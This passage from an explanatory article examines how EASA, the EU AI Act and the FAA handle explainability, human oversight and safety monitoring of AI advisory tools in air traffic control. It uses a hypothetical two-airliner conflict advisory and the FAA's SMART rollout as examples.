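EASA's levels depend on how much authority the software has, so the same piece of advice can fall under several of them. Software that only shows the two airliners' forecast gap of 4 miles is Level 1A, and software that also proposes the right turn is Level 1B. At Level 2A, the software carries out tasks under a fixed division of labour. For example, it might send the turn to the cockpit by data link while the controller watches and can override it. At Level 2B, the software and the controller share a goal and can pass tasks back and forth as traffic changes. At Level 3A, the software decides and acts, but a person can still override it, which is no longer possible at Level 3B. EASA also has a Level 0 for background analysis that has no link to a decision.

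In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, notes that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until about 2050. For years to come, therefore, most systems that need approval will advise a person and wait for that person to decide.

A controller handling 20 other aircraft with one minute to act may have little choice but to accept the system's advice. EASA told the conference of Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026 that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

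### Testing the two-airliner advisory against EASA's objectives

Under the 2024 concept paper, developers have to work out what explanation the user needs for each output that matters to the user's task, and this may be very little. A command that leaves the pilot only a few seconds to react could meet the objectives with no explanation on the screen. This makes the objectives easier to reconcile with the trials, in which many controllers wanted less explanation than researchers had prepared.

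Where users do need an explanation, EASA sets several objectives for it. The short version of the two-airliner advisory, with its gap before and after the turn and its assumption about level flight, does fairly well:

| EASA's objective for an explanation | In the two-airliner advisory |
|---|---|
| Clear and unambiguous | "Passes B at 4 miles (minimum 5)" has only one reading |
| Lets the user judge whether the action is appropriate | The controller can compare 4 miles with 9.5 and check the assumption that both aircraft stay level |
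| Suits the task and the user's expertise | Miles and minutes, without the formula |
| Comes at a useful time | Appears with the advisory, six minutes before the aircraft pass |
| Offers more detail on request | The "Why?" button lists the alternatives |
| Valid | The 4 miles must be the figure that the software really used |

The last objective is harder to meet if the turn came from a model like the imitating network described earlier, which never calculates a gap. The display could then show the 9.5 miles as a check on the advice, but not as the model's reason for it.

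The short version is inadequate on uncertainty because it omits both the learned part's confidence level and the result of EASA's check for unfamiliar inputs. With the forecast error assumed earlier, it could add "84% chance of passing within 5 miles". If one aircraft were of a type missing from the training data, it should warn the controller that the forecast may be unreliable. EASA also expects training to cover what users should do about such warnings. Without that training, the warning would give a controller another worry without helping them decide whether to turn the aircraft.

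These measures also matter to investigators. The 2024 paper recommends including the confidence and input checks in the recorded data. The earlier hypothetical incident report has no confidence figure, so an investigator could not tell from it whether the system already had information that cast doubt on its forecast at 10:14.

A developer can meet most of these objectives in many ways, good and bad. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA sets objectives for developers, but no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for achieving them. Werner is writing about how developers show that a learned model is sound, but explanations have the same problem. One company might display a chart of Shapley values and another the forecast gap, and both could say they had explained the output. Until EASA has judged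 some real applications, nobody can be sure which it would accept.

### When the box stays shut

EASA accepts that developers may not be able to make a black-box system transparent enough, so its framework has a separate part called safety risk mitigation. After doing what they can with testing and explanations, developers must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, add another layer of protection. EASA's main example is a monitor that watches the learned component's output and, when something looks wrong, shuts the component off and switches to a conventional backup.

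For the two airliners, the backup could be the straight-line calculation. If the learned forecast put them 8 miles apart and the straight-line calculation put them 4, the system would still raise an alert. The controller would get more false alarms, but an error in the learned model could no longer cause a missed conflict by itself.

As with two alerts from one radar, the value of the second method depends on what it shares with the first. Suppose the learned model misses one conflict in 100 and the straight-line calculation misses one in 20. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same conflict only once in 2,000. But suppose half of the learned model's misses come from errors in the radar track that also defeat the backup. The chance that both miss is then

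0.01 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.00525

or about one in 190. The backup has cut the misses by about half, not by a factor of 20. The doubts that the EASA and Daedalean study raised about simple monitors apply here too.

EASA applies a similar idea to the tools that airlines, manufacturers and control centres use in their own work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need to go through qualification, the process of showing that it can be relied on. If people rely on the output without such a check, it does. An opaque program that plans fuel loads could escape qualification if conventional software recalculated every load. This seems to me the most sensible part of the whole approach

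EASA also restricts where learned components can be used. Aviation engineers grade failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the worse the possible failure, the stricter the assurance level for the part that could cause it. For aircraft, the levels run from A, for catastrophic failures, down to E. In its 2024 paper, EASA does not expect learned components to be acceptable for now at levels A and B, or at the two strictest software levels in air traffic control. Engineers can normally give a part a lower level if an independent part would catch its failure, but EASA does not allow this inside an AI-based subsystem.

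The two-airliner system would probably have to keep its learned forecast out of any function whose failure could directly cause a collision. The forecast could advise the controller six minutes ahead, while a conventional short-term alarm remained the last ground-based defence. This limit may do more for safety than any of the explanation objectives, because it still protects the aircraft when the controller misreads the screen.

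### From a concept paper to proposed rules

EASA previewed its first guidance in 2021, when it covered only Level 1, as Aviation Today (2021) reported. Three texts have followed since 2024:

| Text | Date | What it covers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Data-driven AI that assists people or teams up with them | Proposed specifications |
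| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Draft guidance |

The 2024 paper describes itself as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, and following it does not guarantee approval. It can still affect a company, because EASA may refer to it in the documents that set the terms for certifying a particular product.

EASA publishes draft rules for comment as a "notice of proposed amendment", or NPA. It describes NPA 2025-07 as a set of "detailed specifications" on trustworthy AI, which answer the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Such specifications are technical standards that the agency issues itself, and they are not law on their own. In comments to Halldale, EASA calls explainability a key element in ensuring that operators understand a system's limits and can step in safely. The proposal also starts with a cap on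 how critical an AI system may be, requires traceable records for investigations, and forbids a certified system from learning while in use. Developers can still retrain a model, but they must do so offline and introduce the new version through a documented change. This makes an investigator's job much easier, because the model that gave the advice will still exist days later.

These specifications are generic, so they need a link to the rules for each part of aviation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to provide that link. EASA's terms of reference list many regulations that this work may affect, including those on controller licensing, air traffic services, ground equipment and aerodromes. The second proposal does not seem to have come out yet, as a list of recent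 AI publications that EASA presented in September 2026 included only the first.

Proposed Issue 3 is also unfinished. EASA took comments on it until 12 August 2026, and its website still labelled it "Proposed" on 5 December. At Level 3, which the draft covers for the first time, the end user may be somewhere else or not present at all during the operation, which makes records more important and explanations for immediate use less so.

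The addition of symbolic AI fills a gap in the guidance. For a drone like the one that chose landing sites using a camera-based neural network and written rules, the earlier guidance covered the network but not the rules. EASA had already noticed in 2024 that aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based methods. It classes both combinations of methods and large language models as "hybrid AI".

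It may be hard to tell which software counts as symbolic AI. The preamble to the AI Act excludes software that only executes rules written by people, but includes systems that infer conclusions from encoded knowledge. The hand-written logic of TCAS II seems to fall under the exclusion. The four conflict rules described earlier would too if a programmer wrote them as ordinary code, but might count as AI if they were given to an inference engine. The controller would see the same proof either way, so it would be strange if only one version had to meet the AI objectives.

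### The AI Act's indirect route into aviation

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act deal with explanation and human control. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the "deployer" to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The deployer here would be the control centre or airline that uses the system. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known conditions in which it could be dangerous, and how to collect and read its logs.

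Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a system's instructions to describe any technical means of explaining its output "where applicable", so a system without such means doesn't automatically break the rule. Much of the required information could also be in a manual that the controller hasn't read since training. EASA's objectives go further because they cover the information the end user can get when making a decision.

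Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The case of the pilots who followed a recommendation to Hanover without considering the other traffic suggests that awareness may not be enough.

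Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act do not apply directly to aircraft equipment. The Act puts aviation in a group of industries with their own safety law and exempts their products from most of its text. Article 108 instead amends the EU's main aviation regulation, known as the Basic Regulation. Under the amendment, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components for airworthiness, air traffic management or drones. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's attempt to adapt those requirements to aviation.

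"Taken into account" leaves regulators some room, which they need in aviation. Under Article 14, an overseer must be able to disregard the system in any particular situation. Pilots can physically disregard a TCAS II command, but under the rules in place since the Überlingen collision, they are not supposed to. If a future collision-avoidance system contained a learned part, a regulator who copied Article 14 word for word could encourage pilots to disregard its commands, the behaviour that led to 71 deaths at Überlingen.

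The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its original text applied the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to systems it lists by use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

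A control centre does not become obliged to explain an advisory on any of these dates. Article 108 has applied since August 2026 at the latest, but it binds the people who write aviation rules, not the companies that build the software. Those companies' duties will begin when the EU adopts the rules that EASA's second proposal is meant to prepare.

### The American approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, is a strategy rather than a rule. It proposes to work within existing aviation safety requirements, to begin with low-risk uses and to extend approval as experience grows. Like EASA, the FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

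The two agencies differ more in how they describe the human role. EASA writes about humans and AI as a team that can cooperate or collaborate. The FAA's roadmap warns against treating AI as a person and says responsibility should stay with the people who design and use it. The FAA's wording has an advantage, since a controller cannot share blame with software. But it doesn't specify what a developer should put on the controller's screen, which EASA's objectives at least begin to do.

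The largest American test of AI advice so far is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), which looks for congestion before aircraft take off and recommends routes and departure times. FAA's *Modern Skies* (2026) announced in June that the company Air Space Intelligence would build it. The company already sells a similar tool to Alaska Airlines. Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that this tool suggests more efficient routes to dispatchers but does not decide them.

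*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington study SMART's data and forward recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The command centre sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Under EASA's scheme, SMART would probably be Level 1, and a poor recommendation would be more likely to cause a delay than a collision.

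What controllers are told is less clear. AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in spring 2026 that a controller would get a notice that a slight change to one aircraft's path could prevent a conflict an hour and a half or two hours ahead. Ryan describes a process that runs through managers instead. The FAA's one-page fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, promises a shared picture of schedules, weather and capacity, but doesn't mention reasons or confidence figures for individual recommendations.

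A controller would need both of these to make sense of a notice like the one Duffy described. If an aircraft flies at 450 knots and the forecast of its speed is wrong by 1%, its forecast position will be off by 0.45 miles after six minutes and 9 miles after two hours. Nobody can say two hours ahead whether two particular aircraft will pass 4 miles apart or 12. A two-hour forecast can show that a sector is likely to be crowded, which is a good reason to move a flight. But the controller can't check that forecast on the radar screen, because some of the aircraft will be 900 miles away or still at the gate.

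SMART began around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend it until the agency had answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards the system had to meet before it went nationwide. On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the FAA announced it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en route control centres. According to Ryan, the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training.

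The FAA both runs and regulates American air traffic control, so it is checking a system it bought for itself. In its early results, SMART helped reroute 180 flights, or fewer than four a day, and saved each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. Those figures measure efficiency. To judge whether people are relying on the system appropriately, it would be more useful to know how many recommendations local managers rejected and how often they were right to do so.
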